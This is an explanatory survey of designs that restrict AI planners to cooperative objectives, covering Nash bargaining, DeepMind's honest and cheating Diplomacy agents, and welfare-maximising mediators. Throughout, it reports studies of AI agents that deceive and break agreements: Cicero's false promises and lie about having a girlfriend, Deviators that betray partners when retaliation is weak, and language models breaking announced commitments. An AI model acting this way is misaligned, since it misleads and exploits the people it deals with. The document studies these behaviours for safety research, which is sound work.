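# Restricting AI planners to cooperative objectives so that they cannot search for ways to defeat their counterparts

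## How a planner uses predictions of other agents, and three ways to restrict it

An AI system that mediates a dispute, negotiates a price or plays a strategy game with people has to predict how they will respond to its actions. Such a system is a planner, meaning that it chooses actions by predicting their consequences, including the responses of other agents. Each person or agent whose responses it predicts is a counterpart.

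A planner can use its predictions to help a counterpart or to harm it. If it can predict which wage offers a trade union would accept, it can look for the settlement that does most for both sides, or for the lowest offer the union would sign. Looking for the lowest offer is an example of adversarial search, which means searching for actions that gain at a counterpart's expense, given its predicted responses. Several designs aim to prevent adversarial search while keeping the predictions. Some give the planner a cooperative objective, a goal that counts every party's gains positively, as in agents for the board game Diplomacy that look for fair bargains. Some let the planner make proposals but not act on them, and some deny it information about the parties.

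### The parts of a planner

What a planner does depends on its objective, on the actions open to it, and on its counterpart model, which is whatever it uses to predict a counterpart's choices (the counterpart's preferences, say, or its beliefs, or simply a record of its habits). The planner takes each available action *a* in turn, and the counterpart model supplies a predicted reply *r(a)*. In the simplest case the reply is the counterpart's best response, the action that serves it best given what the planner has done. Action and reply together fix a payoff for each side, u_P for the planner and u_C for the counterpart. The objective W turns the two payoffs into one score, and the planner picks the action that scores highest:

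a* = argmax over a of W( u_P(a, r(a)), u_C(a, r(a)) )

Suppose a planner has three moves, L, M and R, and the counterpart's best responses lead to the payoffs below. If the two sides reach no deal, both get 0.

| Move | Planner's payoff | Counterpart's payoff | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| M | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| R | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A planner that adds the payoffs picks L, and so does one that multiplies them. A planner that counts only its own payoff picks M. One that minimizes the counterpart's payoff picks R, even though R earns it 4 less than M. The four planners have the same moves and make the same predictions, and they differ only in W.

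The cooperative planner also needs at least as much information as a self-interested one. A self-interested planner needs to predict what the counterpart will do, and it uses the counterpart's payoffs only for that. A planner that maximizes the sum or product of both agents' payoffs needs the counterpart's payoffs to calculate its objective, and a planner trying to harm the counterpart would use the same payoffs.

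### The welfare sum and the Nash product

A welfare objective is the sum of all parties' utilities, possibly weighted: W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ. The Nash bargaining solution multiplies instead of adding, and it measures each party's gain from the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if no deal is made. With F for the set of feasible outcomes, v₁ and v₂ for the two payoffs and d₁ and d₂ for the disagreement payoffs, it is the outcome that solves

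maximise (v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂), subject to v in F, v₁ ≥ d₁ and v₂ ≥ d₂.

John Nash derived this rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) from four conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. No other feasible deal should be better for both sides. If the situation is symmetric, the two sides should gain equally. Removing deals that nobody would have chosen should not change which deal is chosen, and neither should changing the units of either side's utility.

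In Nash's own example, maximizing the product of two people's gains selects a different trade from maximizing their sum. Bill and Jack have nine small goods between them and can barter. The product selects a trade in which Bill gives a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. The largest possible sum of gains is 18, one unit more than in that trade, and several trades reach it. In one of them, Bill gives up only the book and takes all four of Jack's goods, so Bill gains 20 and Jack loses 2. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the utilitarian sum does not usually count as a bargaining solution, because it can leave a party worse off than no deal. If Jack can refuse, the planner will predict his refusal and look for another trade, but the welfare sum does not protect him if the planner can carry out the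 trade without his consent.

The sum is also sensitive to its weights. In the example with L, M and R, if the counterpart's weight stays at 1, any weight above 1.5 on the planner's own payoff moves the choice from L to M. The planner then takes the exploitative move, even though its objective is still a welfare objective that gives every party a positive weight. Rescaling payoffs does not change which move maximizes the Nash product, but changing the disagreement point can. If the planner could get 3.5 without any deal, the product would be 0.5 × 4 = 2 for L and 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 for M, so the planner would choose M.

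Somebody has to supply the disagreement point, and one standard way of computing it requires a small adversarial search, even when the goal is a fair deal. *Bargaining*, a set of lecture notes, takes each player's disagreement payoff to be the most that player can guarantee whatever the other does. In the notes' worked game, the guarantees are 15/7 and 2, and the Nash solution is 25/7 and 24/7. To find the other side's guarantee, a planner has to work out how low its own most damaging play could push the other side's payoff. Nash avoided this search by assuming that neither bargainer can affect the other without consent. He also assumed that the two are equally skilled and fully know each other's preferences. The assumption of equal skill fails when a planner predicts its counterpart far better than the counterpart predicts it.

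Reasonable people can also want different cooperative objectives. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers a game with two good outcomes, worth (4,1) and (2,2). Maximising the sum of the payoffs favours (4,1), maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours (2,2), and maximising the Nash product favours tossing a fair coin between them. Agents trained separately on different welfare functions may then fail to cooperate at all. An algorithm described as cooperative can still include punishment. One algorithm that Stastny and colleagues tested learns a policy that maximises welfare and a separate punishment policy for use when the other player defects.

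### Restricting the actions or the model

The designer can leave the objective unchanged and remove some of the planner's available actions. If M and R are removed, the planner plays L whatever its objective. Real cases are rarely this simple, because the designer would have to know in advance which moves are exploitative. A cruder but more practical restriction is to make the planner propose-only, so that it can suggest options to the parties but cannot carry them out or act on a party's behalf. An acting mediator, by contrast, makes moves for those who delegate to it. If every option in the example needs the counterpart's consent, the counterpart has no reason to accept R, because it does no better under R than by walking away. But M gives the counterpart 1 instead of 0, so a self-interested planner would keep proposing it.

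Restricting the counterpart model means withholding some of the information the planner would need to predict the counterpart's replies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a version of this for narrow AI systems, in which developers choose a training domain that gives the system no expert knowledge of persuasion or hacking. The drawback is that a mediator without information on what the parties want cannot compute a welfare sum either.

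It is also unclear how long the planner would remain without the missing model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof recovers the model by letting the agent choose between two goals. In one, an action repeated many times must lead to a certain state at most k times; in the other, it must do so more than k times. The agent's first move shows which outcome it treats as more likely, and varying k narrows down the probability that the action leads to that state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and that see only part of their surroundings.

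These theorems concern an agent's environment rather than counterparts specifically. They assume that the environment is finite and its transition probabilities stay fixed, so they would apply to a counterpart with settled habits but not to one that learns. They also do not cover a narrow mediator that is competent at one task. They do suggest that removing an explicit counterpart model from a very general agent may achieve little, because the agent's ability to influence its surroundings would still contain much of the same information.

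### Counterparts that expect exploitation

So far the predictions have been the same for every objective, but that holds only while the counterpart does not know or does not care what the planner's objective is. Suppose the counterpart loses 2 by entering talks. If it expects L, it comes out 2 ahead and takes part. If it expects M, it would end up 1 behind, so it stays away and the planner gets 0. A planner with a reputation for fairness therefore gets 4, while an exploiter gets 6 if it passes for fair and nothing if it is known to be an exploiter. In this setting, an adversarial planner has to hide its objective to gain anything, and a cooperative planner does not.

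Ortega and Legg (2018), in *Modeling Friends and Foes*, built a model in which friendliness and hostility are two ends of one scale. An agent chooses an action X and its environment chooses a response Z, which together give the agent a payoff U. Each side has a habitual strategy Q and departs from it to a new strategy P, at a cost that grows with the distance D between the two (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). The quantity at stake is

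J = E[U(X,Z)] − (1/α)·D(P(X)‖Q(X)) − (1/β)·D(P(Z)‖Q(Z)).

The parameter α sets how strongly the agent can react to the environment, and the size of β sets how strongly the environment can react to the agent. The environment acts to raise the agent's payoff when β is positive and to lower it when β is negative. When β is zero, the environment keeps to its habitual strategy, Q. In all three cases, its best response is P(z) ∝ Q(z)·exp(β·U(z)), where U(z) is the agent's expected payoff if the environment plays z.

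The model is worrying for planners because changing one sign turns a friend into a foe, but the two cases are not fully symmetric. Ortega and Legg applied it to a slot machine that places a reward behind one of two arms and by default chooses the first arm 40% of the time. A player who always commits to one arm, with each arm chosen equally often, wins about 72% of rounds against a friendly machine (β = 1), 28% against a hostile one (β = −1) and 13% against a very hostile one (β = −2). A player who tosses a coin wins 50% against all of them. Randomising therefore makes a hostile machine's access to the player's strategy useless, whereas a player facing a friendly machine does better by being predictable. A foe has to deal with a counterpart that randomises, and may have to randomise too. However, the model covers only one round and simply assumes that the environment has access to the player's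 strategy. Nobody can yet identify β in a trained neural network.

In an experiment closer to that case, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*) trained a small language model to steer how another copy learned over repeated play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, two ordinary learners settled on mutual defection and earned 1 point a round each. The steering model earned 3.96 and its opponent earned 0.10. The steering model first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it at the level that kept the opponent cooperating, and only later let it decline further. It had to keep up that cooperation for longer against opponents that started out more inclined to defect.

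The same method produced mutual cooperation in every run when the steering model's payoffs were changed so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest payoff. In both cases, the model had no separate model of its opponent; its prompt held the last round and a running tally of earlier ones. Whether the opponent gained or lost depended almost entirely on the objective. Yet when Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the steering model with the sum of both players' payoffs, it cooperated while its opponent defected. The total is still larger with one cooperator than with none, so a welfare objective can make a planner easy to exploit. These results come from games with two moves and a model of about two billion parameters, and the opponents did not take into account that anyone was steering them.

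### Where the concern comes from

The worry about double use developed within cooperative AI, a research field that studies how AI systems and people can achieve joint gains. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), an early agenda for the field, lists understanding others, communicating and making commitments among the skills that cooperation needs, and notes that each also serves coercion. Understanding a target reveals its weaknesses. An agent that has learned to send messages others take as honest can use them to deceive, and a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit in an introductory course from the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds theory of mind, the ability to infer what another agent believes, wants and intends. *Cooperative AI*, a post by a member of the foundation's staff, calls these "the very same capabilities" that deception,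 manipulation and extortion require, but defends the field on the grounds that others are developing them anyway.

The 2020 agenda argues, more hopefully, that if everyone becomes better at coercion, the gains largely cancel, much as two chess players who both train stay evenly matched, while gains in cooperation add up. That seems right for rivals of similar strength. It is much less reassuring for a single AI mediator that understands all the parties better than they understand it, because nothing cancels the mediator's advantage.

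The other hope is to develop the beneficial uses first. In a seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) series, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence" and argued that no one can tell whether it is happening without a rigorous measure. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests some capabilities to develop first, such as contracts that bind several parties at once, which may favour cooperation more than one-sided commitments do. Restricted planners share this aim, but try to separate beneficial from harmful uses within a single system.

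### What it would mean for a restriction to work

The claim that a restriction works can mean three things. The weakest, and the easiest to check, is that the restricted system does not behave adversarially. The strongest is that it lacks the ability to plan against a counterpart. An intermediate claim is that the system has this ability but would have to be changed substantially before it used it. The welfare planner in the example with L, M and R behaves well, but it has everything it needs to behave badly, and changing one weight would make it do so. A system that needed months of retraining and new data would be much harder to turn adversarial, even if both behaved identically today.

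Funders and researchers already draw part of this distinction. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, separates capabilities (what a system can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls for tests of both cooperative and manipulative capabilities. One such test is an experiment on whether learning to model a counterpart also teaches a system to mislead it.

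Ability is hard to measure. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) compares the payoffs of aggressive and cooperative game strategies written by the same language models. Aggressive strategies earned between 0.454 and 0.925 times as much as cooperative ones, and prompting the models to refine their strategies raised this ratio in all four models. A model with a low ratio is not necessarily harmless, because the ratio includes the aggressor's earnings but not the victim's losses.

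The most informative result so far on distance required no retraining. *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) gave seven language models ten invented civic disputes, such as where to site a homeless shelter, and asked for help arguing one side. It then asked for the sharpest framing, with brief caveats and less room for the opposition. Another language model scored the responses on a five-point scale. After the second request, help with manipulation rose by 1.17 points on average and attention to dissenting concerns fell by 1.67. Claude Haiku's manipulation score rose from 1.0 to 2.6, even though it had refused or redirected every open request to fake a consensus. A short system prompt telling the models to keep opposing concerns in view partly reversed these changes. GPT-5.4's score, which had risen from 1.0 to 2.1 under pressure, fell to 1.3 with the prompt.

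## Diplomacy agents that search for Nash bargaining deals

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built agents that looked for deals benefiting both sides, then modified the same agents to cheat. They kept the agents' neural networks frozen throughout, so the honest and treacherous versions had the same means of predicting the other players, and any difference between them came from how they used the predictions.

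In Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets on an old map of Europe and compete for provinces called supply centres. A player who controls more than half of them wins. Two equally strong units that try to move into the same province block each other, so a player often needs support from another player's unit to advance. Players negotiate before each turn, and then all their orders take effect at once. The rules don't require players to keep their promises. Human players negotiate in conversation, but DeepMind's agents exchanged formal contracts.

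### How the agents find a deal

Each agent uses a policy network, which estimates how likely each player is to make each possible move in a given position, and a value network, which estimates each player's chance of winning from that position. DeepMind had trained both in an earlier project, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in a version of the game without communication. Together, the two networks serve as the agent's counterpart model.

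An agent that has signed no contract samples a number of candidate moves from its own policy and a number of likely moves by the other six players. It works out the position to which each combination leads and averages its own chance of winning over the samples:

Q_i(c) = (1/M) · Σ V_i( T(s, c, b_m) ), summed over m = 1, …, M

Here s is the current position, c is the candidate move and b_m is one sample of the other players' moves. T applies the rules of the game to a position and a set of moves to give the next position, and V_i is player i's estimated chance of winning. The agent plays the candidate with the highest Q_i. It has to work from samples because each turn has between 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal moves.

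A contract between two players lists the moves each may make next turn. To obey it, an agent sets the probability of every other move to zero before sampling. Kramár and colleagues tried two kinds of contract. One, the peace contract, forbids each player to attack the other's units or enter its supply centres. An agent proposes peace if it estimates that the contract would raise its own chance of winning, and the contract takes effect only if both players propose it. The agents therefore don't need a cooperative objective to agree to peace.

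The second kind of contract fixes every order that both sides will give next turn, and the agents use the Nash bargaining solution to decide which contracts to propose. The proposer samples moves for itself and its partner, keeps the most promising ones on each side, and scores every pairing by multiplying the two players' gains in winning probability over having no deal. Suppose France and Germany would each have a 15% chance of winning without a deal. A deal that raises both to 19% scores 4 × 4 = 16, while one that raises France to 23% and Germany to 16% scores 8 × 1 = 8, so France proposes the first. Each player then chooses one contract from those it has proposed or received, and a contract binds two players if both choose it.

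The Nash product in this design counts only the two players who sign the deal. The seven players' chances of winning add up to 100%, so in the example the other five players' combined chance falls from 70% to 62%. The product protects Germany from a lopsided deal with France, but it doesn't protect Turkey, which is outside the deal. A mediator with this objective would have to count everyone the deal affects, or it would look for gains at the expense of whoever was left out.

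The agents also pursue fair deals as a means of winning. A partner with other offers will probably turn down a one-sided deal, so a selfish agent has good reason to propose a balanced one. The cooperative objective governs one step in the planner, and the rest is competitive. The step that picks out promising moves gives the partner's prospects less weight than the proposer's own, and an agent with good deals available from several partners chooses the one most favourable to itself.

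Kramár and colleagues compared win rates over 10,000 games in which one to six negotiators played with silent agents that used the same networks. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when contracts fixed every order, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts. Their advantage grew as more of them played, because each had more partners to deal with.

### The selfish search inside the disagreement point

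To score a deal, Kramár and colleagues' agents must estimate the disagreement point, which they do by running a selfish search for both players. Suppose France is considering a deal with Germany. For each country, it picks the sampled move that most improves that country's own chance of winning. It then estimates how each would fare if both made these moves and the other five players followed their usual policies. Finally, it adjusts the two estimates by simulating the deals each side could make elsewhere, since Germany can more easily turn France down if Russia has something better to offer.

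An agent that proposes only fair deals therefore still works out what it would do if it cared only about itself, and what its partner would do. A designer could sometimes avoid this by supplying the disagreement point (the outcome if talks fail) from outside. In a wage dispute, for example, the existing contract might stay in force. In Diplomacy, the position changes every turn, so the agent has to repeat the search each time.

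These moves are selfish without being hostile, because the agent does not look for the move that would hurt Germany most. Nash himself went on to consider that case. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to situations with threats, in which each side first commits itself to an action that it will take if talks fail. The threats then determine the disagreement point. If the two sides can divide a total of S between them in any way they like, the Nash solution gives the first side

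v₁ = (S + d₁ − d₂) / 2.

With S = 10 and disagreement payoffs of 2 each, both sides get 5. Suppose the first side has a damaging action that would leave it with 1 and the other side with −2. By threatening to use it, the first side raises its share to (10 + 1 + 2)/2 = 6.5, even though carrying out the threat would leave it with 1 instead of 2. A bargainer free to choose its threat will therefore look for the action that maximises d₁ − d₂.

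A planner could thus apply the Nash product faithfully to every proposal and still extort its counterpart by choosing a harsher disagreement point. Kramár and colleagues' agents do not do this, but they already estimate both values needed for such a threat. Anyone who restricts a planner to Nash bargaining must also restrict how it chooses the disagreement point.

### Turning the negotiator into a cheat

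Kramár and colleagues built two simple cheating agents that negotiate exactly as the honest agent does. The Simple Deviator signs a contract and then chooses its move as though it had signed nothing. The Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the deal, so it samples the partner's moves only from those the contract allows, then searches all of its own moves, including the forbidden ones, for the best reply. It breaks the contract if the best forbidden move gives it a higher chance of winning than the best permitted one.

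In the example, France and Germany have signed a deal that gives each a 19% chance of winning. If France knows that a German army will leave a province as agreed, France may be able to seize that province and raise its chance to 24%. A Conditional Deviator would break the deal for this gain, and would do so even if the gain only brought its chance to 19.1%.

Under a peace contract, the honest agent also assumes that its partner will keep the peace and picks the move that maximises its own chance of winning. The only difference in its program is that it first rules out the moves the contract forbids. It keeps the contract because of this restriction, and the Nash product has no further influence once the agents have signed a deal.

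Contracts also help a cheat predict what its counterpart will do. Without one, France has to guess which of an enormous number of moves Germany will make. If a contract fixes all of Germany's orders and Germany is honest, France knows exactly what Germany will do, and this knowledge was part of what made betrayal profitable.

Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest negotiators in games that mixed the two types, with win rates measured over 10,000 games. Simple Deviators also beat honest negotiators comfortably. Neither kind of Deviator needed new training. The honest negotiators were unusually easy to exploit, though, because they kept signing and honoring contracts with players who had broken earlier ones. Few people would do that, so these win rates measure what a cheat can gain against players who trust unconditionally.

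### Partners that retaliate

Kramár and colleagues then gave the honest agents two ways to respond to a broken contract. A Binary Negotiator makes no more deals with the offender for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent keeps its own promises but starts trying to make the offender lose. If player j breaks a contract with player i, then i chooses its moves to maximise

V_i − αV_j,

where α sets how much i cares about hurting j. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1. Suppose Germany, after France's betrayal, can choose between a move that leaves Germany at 12% and France at 22%, and a move that leaves them at 10% and 16%. The first scores −10 and the second −6, so Germany gives up 2 points of its own to take 6 from France.

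With α = 1, this is the same kind of difference that a bargainer maximises when choosing a threat in Nash's theory. Without any retraining, the agent built to defend cooperation took on a more hostile objective than that of the cheats, which harm their partners only when they gain from it.

Refusing to deal with offenders sharply cut the Conditional Deviators' advantage and reversed it in some mixes of players. Sanctions were even more effective. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a sanctioner.

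A cleverer cheat would choose its moment. The Learned Deviator keeps all its contracts until a turn when two conditions hold: the immediate gain from cheating is above one threshold, and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. It then behaves like a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. Kramár and colleagues looked for the best thresholds by trying out a grid of values, with one deviator facing six Sanctioning Agents in more than 40,000 games for each pair. The best pairs gave these results:

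| | Peace contracts | Contracts fixing every order |
|---|---|---|
| Additional wins, relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of games with a breach that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The Learned Deviator won more than half of the games in which it cheated. But it cheated only when it was well placed to get away with it, so it would probably have won many of those games anyway. Its advantage across all games was slight. Human players are also known to keep their promises for most of a game and break one late, when the victim can no longer do much about it.

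Exploiting partners who always trusted took no new learning, but beating partners who punished took a lot of computation and gained very little. The second result offers only limited reassurance, because the search adjusted just two numbers and left the networks unchanged, and it was the behaviour of the other six players that discouraged the deviator from breaking agreements. A planner whose counterparts were too weak to retaliate would not face that deterrent, and such weakness is one of the two conditions the Learned Deviator waits for before it breaks an agreement.

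Punishment may also not last. It hurts the sanctioners too, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioners is only close to stable, because an agent can sometimes do slightly better by cheating or by no longer punishing. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) suggest in a companion article, *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, that cooperation may erode unless agents meet repeatedly over many games or have reputations.

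The study has a large limitation as evidence about restricted planners because its networks had learned to attack before they were given a bargaining algorithm. They learned first from people trying to win Diplomacy, and then from playing to win it themselves. The experiments show that adding a cooperative step to such an agent does not remove what it learned about attacking, but they cannot show what an agent would learn from cooperative tasks alone. An agent trained that way might be poor at predicting which moves make a betrayal advantageous.

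### Cicero's honest messages and competitive plans

Meta restricted a different part of its Diplomacy agent, Cicero, which negotiates with people in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league. It scored more than twice its human opponents' average and finished in the top tenth of participants who played at least two games.

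Cicero's planning module predicts what all the players will do, given the position and the conversation so far, and chooses a move for Cicero. A language model then writes messages to fit an "intent", a set of moves planned for Cicero and for the player it is addressing. For the current turn, Cicero's half of the intent is the move it plans to make. The recipient's half is the move that would be best for Cicero among those the recipient seems reasonably likely to make. Cicero gives no weight to the recipient's success, and takes the recipient's interests into account only because they limit what the recipient can plausibly be persuaded to do.

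This arrangement is meant to keep Cicero's messages true to its plans, and it leaves the plans as competitive as before. However, Cicero makes a new plan every time it sends or receives a message and plays the most recent one, so it can break a promise that was sincere when sent. For turns further ahead, the intents come from a model that imitates human players, so a promise about the next game year need not match anything the planner has computed. Even for immediate moves, the messages did not always match the plan. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, before filters removed some of the bad ones. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledged that honest messages could reveal a planned attack to its victim, and they relied partly on these filters to reduce that risk.

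Meta's researchers described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", a claim that the blog post *we need to talk about cicero* quotes and disputes. The survey *AI Deception* (2023) lists cases from Cicero's games that are hard to reconcile with this description. As Austria, Cicero agreed not to attack the human player of Russia and then attacked. As France, it made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. It also told a lie that made it look like a human player with a girlfriend. Cicero could have attacked Russia because it replanned after making the agreement, but replanning would not explain a promise that was false from the start.

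Later measurements suggest that Cicero won chiefly because it chose good moves and was hard to talk out of them, not because it deceived people. If so, even a perfect restriction on its messages would have left most of its advantage over people in place. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) compared Cicero with human players by extracting the moves that messages described and checking them against the moves players first intended and finally ordered. According to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a university account of the research, people deceived more deliberately than Cicero and were better at persuading one another. They also lied more to Cicero once they realised that it was an AI.

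### Broken agreements between language-model agents

General-purpose language models also break agreements in Diplomacy, even without training for the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tracked the promises that four such models made while playing France in eight games each. One copy of GPT-4o identified the promises and another checked them against the orders that followed. The average share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. All four models broke most of their promises to support another player's units (66% to 76%) or to join an attack (60% to 78%), but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

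Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models keep the promises that require the least sacrifice. Lack of skill could produce much the same pattern, because the models rarely gave support orders and often got them wrong when they did. The count of broken promises includes failures to act, whereas a player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing.

Other studies help separate cheating from confusion. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes promises that an agent could have kept but broke from promises that it never had the means to keep. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) counts an agreement as abandoned only if the agent acts against a public commitment without first warning the others, withdrawing the commitment or renegotiating it. *From Apology to Action* (2026) gives examples of both from games in which agents apologise and then keep playing. In one exchange, Claude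 proposed that both sides cooperate and then defected while its opponent cooperated, as a Conditional Deviator would. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation, apparently because it had misread the payoffs.

In simple games, incompetence is less likely to explain a broken promise. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told each of nine models which action it had publicly promised and what the other players had promised, then asked for its real move. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. To measure what a model could gain by breaking its promise, the study assumes, as a Conditional Deviator does, that everyone else keeps their word.

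Unlike a Conditional Deviator, the language models did not take every profitable opportunity. They took 72.9% of those that left the group no worse off and 38.4% of those that came at the group's expense. Something in their training evidently held them back somewhat, even though the prompt told them to maximise their own outcome. Because of that prompt, the experiment is a poor guide to how they would behave with a cooperative objective.

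The same group then let models write their own promises. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five agents played a game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent planned privately, announced a move, and then made its real move. The rate of broken announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in one game and 61.9% in another, and Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. Where the rates were highest, the model had already described the breach in its private plan in more than 90% of cases. But the planning prompt had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

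Broken announcements did not always do harm. In one of the games, five diners split a bill equally. Each gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but a diner who alone orders the expensive dish gets 6.8. Groups of only Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish, then nearly always ordered the cheap one and did well. Claude and GPT-5.2 agents playing together began by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in one another rose, while their payoffs stayed at 2. A test that checked only whether agents kept their word would have rated the second group as more cooperative.

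Trusting models did badly when they were grouped with untrusting ones. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents tended to follow their announcements and order the cheap dish, while the Claude agents ordered the expensive one. The Llama agent earned 0.02 a round on average, and the Claude agents earned 2.62. Letting it announce last, after hearing all the others, made its result slightly worse. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though each agent saw after every round who had broken their word and gave the others a trust score.

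Instructions can make models more cooperative or more adversarial without retraining. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work in which prompts alone turned cooperative negotiators adversarial. When Duffy and colleagues emphatically told a small model to attack, it won nine games out of ten as France, compared with three out of ten under the original prompt.

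Prompts matter for the defence as well. DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents punished a breach because their designers had programmed them to, but a language model may notice a bad partner and do nothing useful about it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated a series of projects, each needing four of the five votes, while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. The others kept trust scores across negotiations and identified the saboteur within a few games. Accurate scores alone did not significantly improve their results. When the researchers also told them how to use the scores in proposing and voting, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose by up to 23 percentage points.

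## Welfare-maximising mediators that punish or pay the parties

In Diplomacy, the agents that searched for fair bargains were also trying to win. A mediator with no side of its own could aim only to maximise the parties' total welfare, but it might still have reason to plan against them. Each party may want to exploit the others' cooperation, and a mediator that can intervene will often use threats or fines to prevent this.

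### Cooperation backed by a threat

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses the game theorists Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz's definition of an acting mediator. Players can move for themselves instead of delegating to the mediator, which can have a different plan for each group of players that delegates to it.

Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Left to themselves, two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each. Now add a mediator that cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects on the delegator's behalf if only one does. The payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

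| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects | Player 2 delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating is now weakly dominant, meaning it never does worse than any other choice and sometimes does better. Two self-interested players will therefore both delegate and get 2 each.

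This works only because the mediator defects against a player who stays out. If it cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, the other player could stay out, defect and get 3. The mediator does not carry out this threat if both players delegate, but it needs a harmful plan in advance, and the players need to know about it. The plan also punishes a player who stays out but cooperates, leaving that player with 0. A mediator that could only recommend moves would not solve the problem because, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CoopEval*, defecting would still be the better choice whatever it recommended.

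*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a much harsher, extreme version of this threat, called the Punishing Mediator. If everyone delegates, it maximises the sum of all players' utilities. If anyone stays out, it uses the delegators to minimise the sum of the outsiders' utilities, however much this harms the delegators. It uses the same information about the players' utilities in both cases. On a restaurant-booking platform, it would send all its users to the restaurant that one outsider had chosen, so that few of them got a table. This is more hostile than the Sanctioning Agents in Diplomacy, which still gave weight to their own prospects.

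Tewolde and colleagues prove that a mediator can secure cooperation with a milder threat than doing a refuser as much damage as possible. Suppose the players would otherwise settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of moves from which no player gains by changing only its own, and some other outcome is better for all of them. The mediator can bring about the better outcome if everyone delegates, and otherwise play the delegators' part in the old equilibrium. A player who alone refuses can then do no better than in the old equilibrium. It misses the gain from cooperating but, if it replies sensibly, ends up no worse off than without a mediator. In the prisoner's dilemma the mild and harsh threats are the same, because defecting is both the equilibrium move and the most damaging one. In larger games they can differ, and the mild threat lets a designer leave out the search for the most damaging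 moves. Neither threat guarantees cooperation, because universal defection remains an equilibrium.

### The Pareto Mediator

McAleer and colleagues' own design drops the threat. Each player submits a move and states whether the mediator may change it. The mediator works out what each delegator would get if everyone's submitted moves stood. It then looks for a set of moves for the delegators that raises their total without leaving any of them below that level. With D for the set of delegators, s for the submitted moves and s′ for the moves after the mediator's changes, it solves

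maximise Σ u_i(s′) over all i in D, subject to u_i(s′) ≥ u_i(s) for every i in D, and s′_j = s_j for every player j outside D.

If fewer than two players delegate, it changes nothing.

If two players in the prisoner's dilemma above delegate and both submit "defect", they would get 1 each, so the mediator makes both cooperate and they get 2 each. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3. A mediator that only maximised total welfare would switch them to mutual cooperation, which raises the total from 3 to 4. The Pareto Mediator doesn't, because the defector would lose 1. It therefore lets one delegator exploit another, and players do best to submit the selfish move and let the mediator improve on it.

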